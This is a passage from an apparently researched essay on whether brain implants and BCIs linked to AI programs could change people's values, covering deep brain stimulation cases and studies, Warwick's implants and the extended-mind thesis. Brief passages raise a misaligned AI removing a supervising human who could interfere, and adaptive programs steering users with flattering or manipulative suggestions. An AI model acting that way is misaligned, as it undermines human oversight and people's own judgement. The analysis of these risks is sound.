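Such a comparison protects someone only if she still cares about the result. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) illustrates the problem with a story about Gandhi. He refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. Someone then offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives.

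The offer is then repeated. On reflection, the original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more, because he can't be sure of remaining a pacifist below 95 per cent. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of his original pacifism. He is a little less worried about losing more, and would be comfortable at 90. Once at 90, he would be comfortable at 85. Each choice is reasonable by the standards he holds when he makes it, but the choices eventually lead to him killing people in the streets of Delhi.

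Refusing even the first pill would avoid this, but would mean turning down a million dollars for a nearly invisible change. Alexander suggests that Gandhi should set a limit in advance and give himself a strong reason to keep it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills or, if he didn't trust himself to keep it, give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. The limit is a "Schelling fence", a somewhat arbitrary line that holds because people have agreed to treat it as special. Gandhi at 95 per cent would be eager to set a new limit at 90, so the original Gandhi has to make the first one strong enough to hold him.

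A person considering an exocortex would be in a similar position, with extra intelligence in place of the money. After the fifth upgrade, she might sincerely think her old worries about a sixth were narrow-minded. She might be right, since people sometimes outgrow their fears. But her new confidence would be poor evidence of that, because we would also expect it if the upgrades had changed her values.

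Her fence would be harder to build than Gandhi's, because he can count his pills and knows exactly what each one does. She could count upgrades or electrodes, but one connection to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex might affect her values more than a thousand to the visual cortex. The upgrades would also make her cleverer, so she might find a loophole in her oath or talk her friend into giving the possessions back. It would be safer to give the decision to someone who had not had the upgrades and was not paid to sell them.

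### Time to notice, compare and stop

Gradual integration still has advantages over doing everything at once. If one upgrade makes a patient callous, doctors can compare her with her earlier self before adding another, and she can ask her family what they think while she still cares about their answer. How to monitor her in practice is a separate problem. Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest kind, although his reason is that it makes the best case for the person's survival.

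Gradual changes can also be harder to notice. If a woman came home from hospital suddenly indifferent to her children, her husband would notice that evening. If the same change took ten years, he might attribute it to age or to the marriage, and he would have changed by then too. Her own memory would not be a reliable check, because she would be judging her past with her present values and perhaps with the device's help. Her present values therefore have to be compared with evidence collected before the first upgrade, such as recorded decisions and the reasons she gave for them.

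Stopping is useful only if there is an earlier state to return to. Early on, doctors could switch off an exocortex and leave its owner with roughly the brain she had before, apart from what it had learned from the device. This becomes harder as her memories move into the device and the original tissue dies. If she discovered after twenty years that her values had drifted, she might lose most of her memories by switching the device off and still not regain her old values.

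## What have brain stimulators done to people's personalities and values?

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a useful comparison for an exocortex because doctors can switch it off and see which of the patient's earlier traits return. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and run wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. The stimulator normally sends pulses of current day and night. Well over 100,000 people have had the operation, most for Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder, and many have lived with the device for years.

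Nobody is sure exactly how the stimulator's current works. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes the hypothesis that it inhibits the neurons around the electrode, as a small injury would, but only while it flows. Most of its effects fade within hours after the stimulator is switched off. However, inserting the electrodes leaves scars, and long-term stimulation may cause minor lasting changes in the brain.

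In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia about the size of a coffee bean, though some patients have them in the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes intrusive thoughts and an urge to repeat certain acts, one target is the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that is important for reward. Researchers treating severe depression have tried stimulating the nucleus accumbens too, as well as the subcallosal cingulate, an area deep in the middle of the frontal lobes.

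Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease aim only to improve movement, but *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* notes that the circuits they target lie next to others involved in emotion and behaviour. Even within the subthalamic nucleus, the lower part is more involved in mood and motivation than the upper part. The current spreads a few millimetres from the electrode, so a slightly misplaced electrode or a higher voltage can affect both parts.

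### Mania with movement, or sanity in bed

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after surgeons put electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he recovered his insight and judgement, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

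The doctors found no setting that gave him both a clear mind and reasonable movement. Leentjens (2017) explains that the range of acceptable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed. The man could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulator was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward.

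The change in his behaviour was large, and it reversed when the doctors changed the current. His decision shows that someone can knowingly accept a device that will impair his judgement if it gives him something else he badly wants. It doesn't show that he endorsed what he did when manic, because he may only have preferred mania to being unable to move.

### Mr B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a subtler change in a man called Mr B., who had suffered from OCD for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted an electrode in each side of his brain, aimed at the nucleus accumbens. His anxiety and obsessions eased within six weeks. After six months of stimulation, with behavioural therapy added during that time, his score on a standard OCD scale had fallen from 33 (extremely severe)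 to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

At about that time, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades he had liked the same music: the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and songs in Dutch. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else and never tired of it. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally went off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again, apparently without noticing the change.

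This pattern is better evidence than a comparison of his tastes before and after surgery, although nobody planned the interruptions as an experiment or hid from him whether the device was working. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the stimulation altered how his brain responded to rhythm and tone. They also consider a less direct explanation, that the music suited his new confidence. When he listened, he walked around the room feeling like the hero of a film. If his confidence fell when the batteries ran out, his taste in music may have changed with it. They doubt his listening was a new compulsion, because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety beforehand and didn't mind being prevented from listening.

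Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash is a trivial example of a value, but it fits the definition of a cyborg value unusually well because he had it only while the stimulator was working. The current carried no information about country music, so it presumably changed what he could find rewarding, and he then happened to hear Cash in a broadcast. An engineer could not have predicted this from the stimulator's settings.

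### What happens to most patients

Striking cases are more likely to be published, so they are weak evidence of how often such changes occur. Randomised trials have established that DBS relieves the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but most evidence about personality comes from weaker study designs.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, came closest to measuring values. Before surgery, they asked Parkinson's patients to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose traits such as humour or optimism, and others chose kindness, independence or their faith in God. Each patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and 6 and 12 months afterwards.

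The average ratings rose. At six months, 23 of the 49 patients rated themselves at least one standard deviation higher on one or more characteristics, and 4 rated themselves that much lower. The care partners' ratings were similar, with 21 patients improving and 4 declining. Random noise would produce about as many falls as rises, so the improvement was probably real. But the study had no comparison group without surgery, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the stimulation caused.

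The study also couldn't detect new values, such as Mr B.'s new taste in music, because its questions covered only characteristics the patients already had. It was also too small to detect rare but severe effects reliably. If DBS made one patient in a hundred manic, a study of 49 people would have about a 61 per cent chance of including no such patients.

In *Impulse Control Disorders and Effort‐Based Decision‐Making in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Amstutz, Petermann and colleagues (2025) measured motivation through patients' choices instead of asking them about it. On each trial, a patient saw a tree with between 1 and 15 apples, each worth about one US cent, and decided whether to squeeze a handle for them. The force required ranged from 10 to 80 per cent of the patient's maximum. Ten patients accepted 82.2 per cent of the offers both before surgery and four months after it. Another 33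 patients, who had had stimulators for an average of 40 months, accepted 76.6 per cent, which was not significantly different. Patients with stimulators did decide faster.

The study tested only ten people before and after surgery, so it could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points. These patients had also cut their dose of dopamine drugs by more than half. Those drugs make people more willing to work for rewards, so the lower dose should have reduced the acceptance rate. The stimulation may have raised it by a similar amount, leaving the average unchanged even though both treatments affected motivation.

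Relatives give a less favourable picture in Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. Seventeen patients with DBS and their close relatives looked back and judged whether the patient's personality had changed. Twelve of the patients thought they had become less extraverted, and 14 of the relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. Eight patients said they had become more agreeable, while several relatives said the patient had become less so. (The paper gives the number of these relatives as four in its abstract and seven in its results.)

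The comparison group makes it harder to attribute the changes to the electrodes. Fifteen other patients had no device in the brain and received a dopamine drug through a pump connected to the intestine, and 11 of their relatives also said the patients had become more neurotic. The scoring probably exaggerated the changes in both groups, because a shift in one of the eight or more items for a trait could count as a change in that trait. The DBS patients had also been treated for a median of four years, compared with half a year for the pump patients, so their disease had more time to progress.

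Disease is an even bigger confounder in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025), which compared 23 Parkinson's patients with DBS, 23 who took only drugs and 23 healthy people. Extraversion averaged 23.0 in the DBS group, 27.6 in the drug group and 29.8 in the healthy group. The two patient groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. But the DBS patients had had Parkinson's for an average of 17 years, almost twice as long as the drug group, and were more depressed. Nobody had measured their personalities before surgery. Arten and Hamdan conclude that DBS had no significant impact on personality, although this fits poorly with their extraversion result.

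### Disease, drugs and recovery

Parkinson's disease damages circuits involved in emotion and motivation, so some patients' personalities would have changed even without surgery. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a systematic review, describes an Australian study that interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months later. The personality changes associated with the disease's progression were the most pronounced. Deep brain stimulation seemed to restore some patients to who they were before they became ill.

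Changes in medication can also affect patients' behaviour after DBS. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 review, describes a study that followed patients with and without DBS surgery for 12 months. Problems such as compulsive gambling at first became less severe in patients who had surgery, but their lower dose of dopamine drugs explained most of the improvement. In the long run, severity did not differ significantly between the two groups. Other patients have developed addictive behaviour for the first time after DBS, probably because surgeons misplaced an electrode or doctors didn't reduce the drugs enough.

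In interviews reported in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described impulsiveness, irritability or selfishness after surgery. Some of these problems disappeared within months, but others remained. One relative said a man who had rarely shown emotion now cried at moving films. His family might see that as a symptom, a side effect or an improvement.

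People may also act differently because they can do more. According to *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, patients mostly seek DBS for larger goals, such as their relationships and pastimes. A woman who starts visiting her grandchildren again because her hands have stopped shaking probably hasn't changed her values.

Doctors treating psychiatric illness may want a patient's personality to change. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* cites the view that DBS has failed if a depressed patient's personality remains the same. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change that would be an unwanted side effect in Parkinson's disease may be part of recovering from OCD. Mr B.'s doctors had presumably hoped he would become more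 confident, even if they had not expected his new liking for Johnny Cash's music.

An improvement in mood after surgery may not be due to the stimulation. In 2017, Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published a trial of subcallosal cingulate stimulation in 90 people with severe depression. All had the operation, but doctors left the stimulators off in a third of them for the first six months. About 20 per cent of those who received stimulation improved substantially, compared with 17 per cent of those who didn't. Hope and medical attention can change people too, so researchers need a comparison of this kind to tell whether stimulation caused the changes reported after surgery.

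### The dispute over personality change

By 2018, philosophers and ethicists had written a great deal about whether DBS threatens a patient's personality, identity and autonomy. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that the claims in this literature went beyond the evidence. They found relatively few studies of patients and many more papers on the ethics of the supposed changes. They also worried that such claims might frighten people away from an effective treatment.

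Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the bubble should be deflated "but not burst". They agreed that ethicists should match their claims to the evidence, but argued that philosophy can help interpret that evidence. Clinicians who responded in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* emphasised that Parkinson's disease itself alters mood, personality and thinking. They also reported that DBS had not significantly changed the values reflected in the activities patients preferred.

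Cyron (2016) argued in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* that it was futile to deny these side effects. Researchers had been reporting them since 1995, when one of the first patients became temporarily confused and had hallucinations.

These positions conflict less than you might expect from the titles. The group studies provide little evidence that DBS usually changes a patient's personality for the worse. But the man with mania and Mr B. each changed back when the current changed, which is strong evidence that stimulation can alter what some people want. The group studies are more useful for predicting what will happen to the next Parkinson's patient, while a few well-documented reversals are better evidence of whether a device could alter someone's values at all.

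Meier and D'Sa suggest a systematic way to look for such effects. When a DBS patient faces an important medical decision, doctors would ask for her preference twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. In an invented example, a woman named Ruth has both Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she doesn't want a demanding operation that could prolong her life. With it off, she feels able to face the operation. She understands the options equally well both times.

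Researchers could use the same method with a values questionnaire, comparing each person's answers on the same day with the stimulator on and off. This would largely rule out disease progression as an explanation for any difference. But switching off the stimulator may also bring back tremor, pain or fear, which could affect the answers. The method would also miss any change the brain had already learned that no longer depended on stimulation.

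### An implant that only gave warnings

A device can affect someone's sense of self without stimulating the brain. In an Australian trial, surgeons gave 15 people with severe epilepsy an implant that recorded activity on the surface of the brain. A program learned each person's patterns and estimated their risk of a seizure, and a hand-held device displayed warnings so that they could take medication or get to a safe place.

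Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the participants. Four felt more confident or more in control. One said he ignored the device and carried on as before. Another became depressed. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, and the device's constant beeping and red lights made her feel sick all the time and unable to control what she was going to do.

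Patient 6, a woman, had the opposite experience. The device felt "like an alien at first", but she gradually grew into it until "it became me". She could bathe and bake safely, slept better and felt able to make decisions without worrying about what might happen. She also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities. They point out that interviews alone can't establish whether such descriptions are accurate.

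The company behind the implant later went bankrupt, and she had to have it removed. In a 2019 article in *Nature*, Liam Drew reported that she grieved for it and told Gilbert, "I lost myself." Removing the device didn't return her to how she had felt before the trial, because she now knew what she was missing.

Her values may have changed very little. She might always have wanted to cook, sleep and live without fear, and the warnings may simply have let her do so. Her attachment to the device was new, but people can become similarly attached to a guide dog or a house. Her case shows that someone can experience a machine as part of herself even when it sends nothing into her brain. The feeling that a prosthesis is "me" is therefore poor evidence that it has integrated with the brain in the way Sotala and Valpola imagine.

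That feeling could also make a device's faults harder to notice. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper, describes interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the system made an error. One got annoyed about a wrong command and assumed their concentration had lapsed. Someone who experienced an exocortex this way might likewise think that a new preference was their own when the device had produced it.

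### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Conventional DBS delivers the same pulses whatever the patient is doing. Adaptive DBS also records from the brain and adjusts the stimulation in response. Skipr's *Nieuwe techniek ingezet bij parkinson verschijnselen* explains that the electrodes continuously measure signals that indicate whether symptoms are present and how severe they are. SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025) reports that a patient at Amsterdam UMC became the first person in the world to receive the treatment outside a study that January.

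Adaptive stimulation might have fewer effects on mood if it delivers less current overall. There seems to be very little evidence either way, because researchers have concentrated on movement. A program that responds only to signs of stiffness or tremor cannot detect that the patient is becoming manic. Adaptive stimulation would also complicate the comparison Meier and D'Sa propose, since "on" would no longer mean one steady state.

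Researchers have also tried to adjust stimulation to a patient's mood. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating a woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. They found a pattern of activity in her amygdala that tended to appear when her symptoms were worse. Her implant stimulated an area near the nucleus accumbens for a few seconds whenever it detected this pattern, and her depression improved rapidly.

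This device is closer to one that could steer a person's values, because it responds to an emotional state and is meant to change it. A severely depressed patient and her doctors can easily agree on which state to correct, but this would be harder with a healthy person. A bad mood after treating a friend unkindly can be useful, and a device that removed it might also remove the person's reason to apologise.

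### From patients to healthy users

None of these devices made anyone more intelligent in the way an exocortex is supposed to. A conventional stimulator has no memories or model of the world, and it doesn't learn. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a person would reach different values by understanding more. They do show that a device can alter motivation without adding understanding, and that it can do so with few connections, since Mr B.'s electrodes had eight contacts in all.

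The patients were also ill, which probably makes the averages look better than they would in healthy people. Someone who has lost her confidence to Parkinson's disease can regain it after surgery, which may offset an unwanted change in another trait, while a healthy user would have less to regain. But doctors deliberately stimulate deep brain structures in these patients, whereas an exocortex would connect mainly to the cortex and might not affect them.

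The cases also suggest how long doctors should wait after each step of a gradual augmentation. Mr B.'s anxiety eased within six weeks, but his taste in music changed only after about half a year, when he happened to hear a particular song. The man who became manic did so three years after getting his electrodes. If engineers had added a part every month and checked for problems before each addition, they would have added several more parts before either change appeared.

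## Why might a link to a program unlike a brain change what a person values?

A program such as a language model could supply many of the facts and options a person reasons with, whereas a brain stimulator can change what she wants but takes no part in her reasoning. Kevin Warwick, the engineer whose term "cyborg values" Sotala and Yampolskiy adopted, thought that a person whose mind was part machine might no longer have human morals.

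### Warwick's argument

Warwick argues in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), and again in *Transhumanism* (2016), that someone who wears glasses remains an autonomous human being, even if the glasses contain a computer. If a computer is connected to her nervous system, however, her thoughts in his view form on a foundation that is part human and part machine. The machine also becomes part of whatever makes her moral decisions, so she may not keep traditional human values. If the computer belongs to a network, she may also lose her autonomy and become a mere node in it.

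Warwick then asks whether such people would regard ordinary humans much the way humans now regard cows or chimpanzees. He expects that anyone who had become a cyborg would be happy with the situation, but that those who wished to remain human might not be.

The weak point in the argument is the step from a different foundation to different values. Someone who goes blind or learns to read thinks differently afterwards, but usually still loves the same people. Warwick doesn't explain which kinds of machine would alter a person's morals, or how. Gerdes similarly complains in *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics* that Warwick raises dilemmas, such as a clash between free will and computer control of thoughts, without giving a framework for dealing with them.

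The comparison with cows also points to a danger that doesn't require new values. Most people who eat beef have ordinary human values. If cyborgs treated everyone else the way people treat cows, the cause might be a human tendency to care less about less intelligent beings, which the machine had left intact and given more scope.

### The implants in Warwick's arm

In August 1998, Warwick tested some of his ideas on himself by having a doctor put a 22-millimetre glass capsule into his upper left arm. It held a radio chip that transmitted an identifying number, so that a computer at the University of Reading could open doors for him, switch on lights and greet him at the entrance. According to Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants*, he had the chip for nine days. Warwick has described growing attached to it and missing it afterwards. But the chip wasn't connected to his nerves,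 so his attachment can't have come from a machine taking part in his thoughts.

Warwick's second implant did connect to his nerves. His *Upgrading Humans via Implants* describes how surgeons in Oxford inserted an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve of his left arm, just below the wrist, in March 2002. It stayed there for 96 days. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) reports that he used it to steer an electric wheelchair and, from New York, to control a robotic hand in Reading. Sensors on the hand sent signals back into his nerve, and he learned to grip an unseen object with suitable force.

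In another experiment he wore a baseball cap fitted with ultrasonic sensors. The closer an object was, the faster the implant stimulated his nerve. His brain took several weeks to recognise the pulses reliably, but he then needed only five or six minutes to learn to use the new sense. He could find his way around a cluttered laboratory blindfolded. He felt frightened when someone moved an object towards him quickly.

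His fright is the result most relevant to values. An old reaction was triggered by a kind of signal that no human evolved to receive, which suggests that existing drives can keep working when a machine supplies new information. Being startled is very different from making a moral decision, though.

Warwick had the implant put in his arm rather than his brain because it seemed "a little bit safer" (Warwick, 2007). The signals therefore reached his brain through an ordinary nerve. His brain did all the interpreting, and no program helped him decide what to do. He and his colleagues measured control, feedback and safety in a single enthusiastic volunteer, and reported nothing about his values. The experiments are useful evidence that an adult can learn to use a new input, but they provide almost no evidence about whether becoming a cyborg would change a person's values.

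Warwick's boundary at the nervous system also looks doubtful. He describes later experiments in which volunteers had small magnets implanted in their fingertips. An ultrasonic sensor made the magnets vibrate, so the volunteers could feel how far away things were. This gave them much the same information as the cap gave Warwick, but through touch. It's hard to see why his method should threaten a person's morals if theirs doesn't. What a program does with information before passing it on seems to matter more than how the information gets in.

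### Does the bigger part take control?

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, De Garis and Kurzweil objected that a merged mind would be almost a pure machine. A brain has a roughly fixed capacity, while computers keep improving, so the machine might eventually perform 999,999 of every million operations.

This assumes that each part influences the pair's choices in proportion to how much computing it does, but small parts often control much larger ones. Byrnes's small steering subsystem, for example, trains the much larger learning subsystem. Warwick describes a planned brain stimulator whose computer, with far less processing power than the patient's brain, would predict a Parkinson's tremor several seconds ahead and send a signal to stop the brain from producing it.

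So a person might stay in charge of a far more powerful program if she made the final choice. Suppose a woman is choosing which of 100 towns to live in. The program ranks them by its own criterion and shows her the top five. She examines these carefully and picks the one she likes best. Suppose also that the program's criterion is unrelated to hers, so a town it ranks highly is no more likely than any other to rank highly by her criterion.

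By the program's criterion, the five towns beat an average of 97 of the 100. Her reasons for choosing among them have nothing to do with that criterion, so her choice is also at about the 97th percentile of the program's ranking. By her own criterion, the five are just a random sample. The best of *k* random options out of *n* has an average rank, counting from the bottom, of

*k*(*n* + 1) / (*k* + 1)

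With *k* = 5 and *n* = 100, this is 84.2, so she prefers her choice to about 83 of the 100 towns. If the program shows her only one town, it will on average be at about the 50th percentile of her ranking.

She makes the final decision among the five, but the town she chooses still fits the program's criterion better than hers. The program's computing power hasn't helped her, because five towns picked at random would have served her equally well. If it searched 1,000 towns instead of 100, the chosen town's percentile would rise from 97 to 99.7 by the program's criterion but stay at 83 by hers.

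This partly supports de Garis. The program alone would have picked its top-ranked town, at the 99th percentile of its ranking, and her involvement only lowers that to the 97th. An observer who saw only the choices might think the pair was nearly a pure machine. But the program has this influence because it makes the shortlist, and a much simpler program that made the same shortlist would have just as much.

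A veto that she can use repeatedly would help her more. Suppose the program offers towns one at a time, starting from the top of its ranking, and she rejects each until she reaches one in the top tenth of her own ranking. On average she looks at about nine towns. The one she accepts is at about the 95th percentile of her ranking and the 91st of the program's, so she does slightly better than the program.

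However, the veto takes time and attention. If the program needed a hundred decisions an hour, she couldn't consider nine options for each. She would also have to know how good the best tenth of towns were, which is difficult when she has seen only a few towns.

### Why the program must already share her aims

The outcome depends even more on how the program's criterion relates to the woman's. If they are identical, her favourite town is on the shortlist and she picks it. If they are exactly opposed, the shortlist contains her five worst towns, and the best of them beats only four others. Partial agreement also helps a great deal. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, a program that showed her only one town would still give her one at about the 82nd percentile on average. That is nearly as good as choosing from five towns shortlisted by an unrelated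 criterion.

The quality of the connection made no difference to any of these figures. The calculation assumed that she could judge every town she saw without error, and the result still depended on the criterion the program already had. A better link could give the program more information about what she wanted, but that information alone would not make it serve her aims. The program's designers would have to build it to use the information that way.

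The blogger niplav reaches a similar conclusion in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* about proposals to make AI safe by merging people with it. In 2017 the writer Tim Urban described Elon Musk's hope that an AI could become a third layer of the mind. Its ideas would feel like the person's own, just as hunger does, even though hunger comes from a different part of the brain than most deliberate thought. niplav replies that the brain's older, emotional circuits are a poor comparison because they are not a more intelligent system with different goals.

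In niplav's view, most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer. If an implant made someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. If the AI pursued some other goal as effectively as it could, it would have a reason to remove her from the system, because she could interfere. Merging would therefore help only if the AI was already aligned with human goals or did not maximise anything.

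niplav also considers a more promising use of the link, in which a person's brain signals tell the AI how desirable she finds various outcomes. That could bring the program's criterion closer to hers. But niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, doubts that the brain stores ultimate goals separately from plans and habits in a form that an AI could use.

### From different choices to different values

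So far the woman has kept the same criterion. The program has changed what she does, but not what moves her or what she endorses. Her motives and endorsements might change later, because people learn what they enjoy partly from what they try. If the program only suggests large cities, she will have many chances to become fond of theatres and crowded streets, and few to become fond of silence. After ten years she may sincerely say that she is a city person. She would then hold a cyborg value even if the program had never sent a signal to any part of her brain involved in reward.

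A program that stimulated her brain could influence her more directly. It might make one option feel more attractive as she considered it, much as Mr B.'s stimulator seems to have made Johnny Cash's music more rewarding. niplav points out that people have had plenty of practice resisting manipulation through speech, but none resisting it through signals to their neurons. A link that only read from the brain would avoid this danger, though not the one from the shortlist.

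Nick Bostrom has speculated about something more extreme, that people might outsource so many skills to non-conscious modules that they stopped experiencing anything.

### People have always thought with tools

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to be less alarmed in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook of useful facts everywhere. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address counts as one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. On this view, a person's mind can include things outside the skull that are nothing like neurons.

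Clark developed the idea in his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, arguing that humans by nature build tools such as writing into their thinking. Pedace, Balmaceda and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Born Transhumans*, also use the extended mind to argue that humans are naturally transhuman. *Cyborgs r us* (2004) argues that people could carry or wear the tools a cyborg would have built in, so implanting them may be less threatening and less exciting than it sounds.

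Warwick accepts that existing technology may alter morals to some extent, but says they have mostly stayed the same. He thinks cyborgs would be different because the machine would be part of the brain, where moral decisions take place. Clark and Chalmers have a good answer to this, since Otto's notebook would do the same job if surgeons could put it inside his head.

But their argument doesn't show that a person's values would stay the same. Writing and printing are as unlike neurons as any computer, and they helped to change what millions of people believed about religion and politics. The history of human tools suggests that people can absorb a new one and remain recognisably human, though their values may change a good deal in the process.

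Otto's notebook also differs from a modern program in ways that matter for values. It does nothing until he opens it, so he has time to reconsider. A fast program might offer an answer before he had formed his own view, leaving him nothing to compare it with. The notebook's contents stay the same however he reacts to them. An adaptive program could learn which suggestions he accepts, and these might be the ones that flatter him or relieve his anxiety, not the ones he would endorse after thinking.

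Otto can also turn back to an old page of his notebook and see that he wrote it himself. Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook qualified as part of his mind partly because he trusted it automatically and had consciously endorsed each entry, although they were less sure that the endorsement was necessary. The woman choosing a town has never endorsed the program's criterion and can't see the 95 towns it left out. If she trusts the shortlist as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, the program may well count as part of her mind, but that trust makes her less likely to notice its influence.

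All of these differences could arise with a program on a phone, and researchers have begun to measure how AI assistants affect the views of people without implants. An implant would probably make them worse by leaving even less time between a suggestion and a decision.

### A model that ranks brain tissue as the greater risk

One recent model seems to reverse Sotala and Yampolskiy's ranking, making the brain-like addition look more dangerous than the machine. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares adding brain organoids to a brain, connecting it to external machines, and doing both. The model assigns organoids an "uncontrolled" identity risk and machines none, but it rates organoids better than machines on consent, meaning whether the person's decisions remain her own. It rates the hybrid as the best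 compromise.

The result for identity follows from an assumption. Kitamura defines the risk as a function *f*(*S*), where *S* is the size of the added organoid, that is zero when *S* is zero and rises as *S* grows. A machine contains no organoid, so its identity risk is *f*(0) = 0, however large it is and whatever it does to the person. Kitamura lists "loss of individuality" among the ethical concerns about brain-machine interfaces, but the model has no term for it.

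The hybrid's advantage depends on the same assumption. If machines and organoids were instead equally risky for a given amount of added capacity, and their risks added up, the comparison would depend on how risk rose with capacity. If risk rose in proportion to capacity, ten units of organoid would be as risky as a hybrid with five units of each. If it rose with the square of capacity, the hybrid would be half as risky (25 + 25 against 100). If it rose with the square root, the hybrid would be about 40 per cent riskier. Nobody knows which is closest to the truth, so the model gives no real reason to prefer a hybrid.

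The part about consent has more substance. Kitamura assumes that the processing that makes consent valid must happen in the user's brain. If Φ is the brain's capacity and *F* is the information it exchanges with the machine, the amount of processing available for consent is

*C* = *g*(Φ, *F*), with *F* ≤ Φ

where *g* increases with both quantities. It follows that *C* can never exceed *g*(Φ, Φ), however powerful the machine becomes. This is the same bottleneck as in the choice of a town, where a program that searched ten times as many options did not help the woman examine any more of them. But the limit concerns only how much she can process. A biased shortlist of five towns could mislead her even if it used a tiny fraction of her brain's capacity.

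The limit does not apply to organoids because Kitamura counts them as part of the user's brain, so adding tissue raises Φ. But new tissue lacks the user's history, and if it led her to agree to things she would once have refused, the consent would still count as authentically hers under the model.

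## Do AI systems that help people think and communicate already shift their choices and views?

Several BCIs already pass brain signals through an AI that helps determine what their users write or do, and many people without implants use similar assistants on a screen. No implant yet contains a program like the one that shortlisted towns, however.

An assistant might change a person's wording, opinions, behaviour or values, and evidence of one change is often weak evidence of another. A woman who accepts the suggestion "Best wishes" where she would have typed "Love" has changed her wording. If an assistant persuades her that a new road would reduce traffic, she may change her opinion of the road and vote for it while caring about clean air and short journeys as much as before.

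### From brain signals to a fluent sentence

The decoder in a typical speech BCI estimates how likely it is that the user is attempting each speech sound. These estimates are noisy, so the system combines them with a language model, which has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which. In its simplest form, the calculation is

*P*(words | signals) ∝ *P*(signals | words) × *P*(words)

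where the first factor on the right is the evidence from the brain and the second comes from the language model.

Suppose a man in a care home tries to say "I want to live here". The recorded signals are twice as likely if he is attempting "live" as if he is attempting "leave", but the language model gives "I want to leave here" five times the probability of "I want to live here". The combined odds are 5 to 2 in favour of "leave", so the system prints the opposite of what he meant, with about 71 per cent confidence. His nurse could not tell from the sentence that it was wrong.

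The language model usually helps. Khajehnejad and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a man who could no longer speak intelligibly. A classifier using only his brain signals correctly identified 47.1 per cent of the words he attempted from a set of 50. When he attempted whole sentences and a language model helped decode them, the median word error rate was 25.6 per cent. The two figures come from different tasks, but the language model probably explains much of the improvement.

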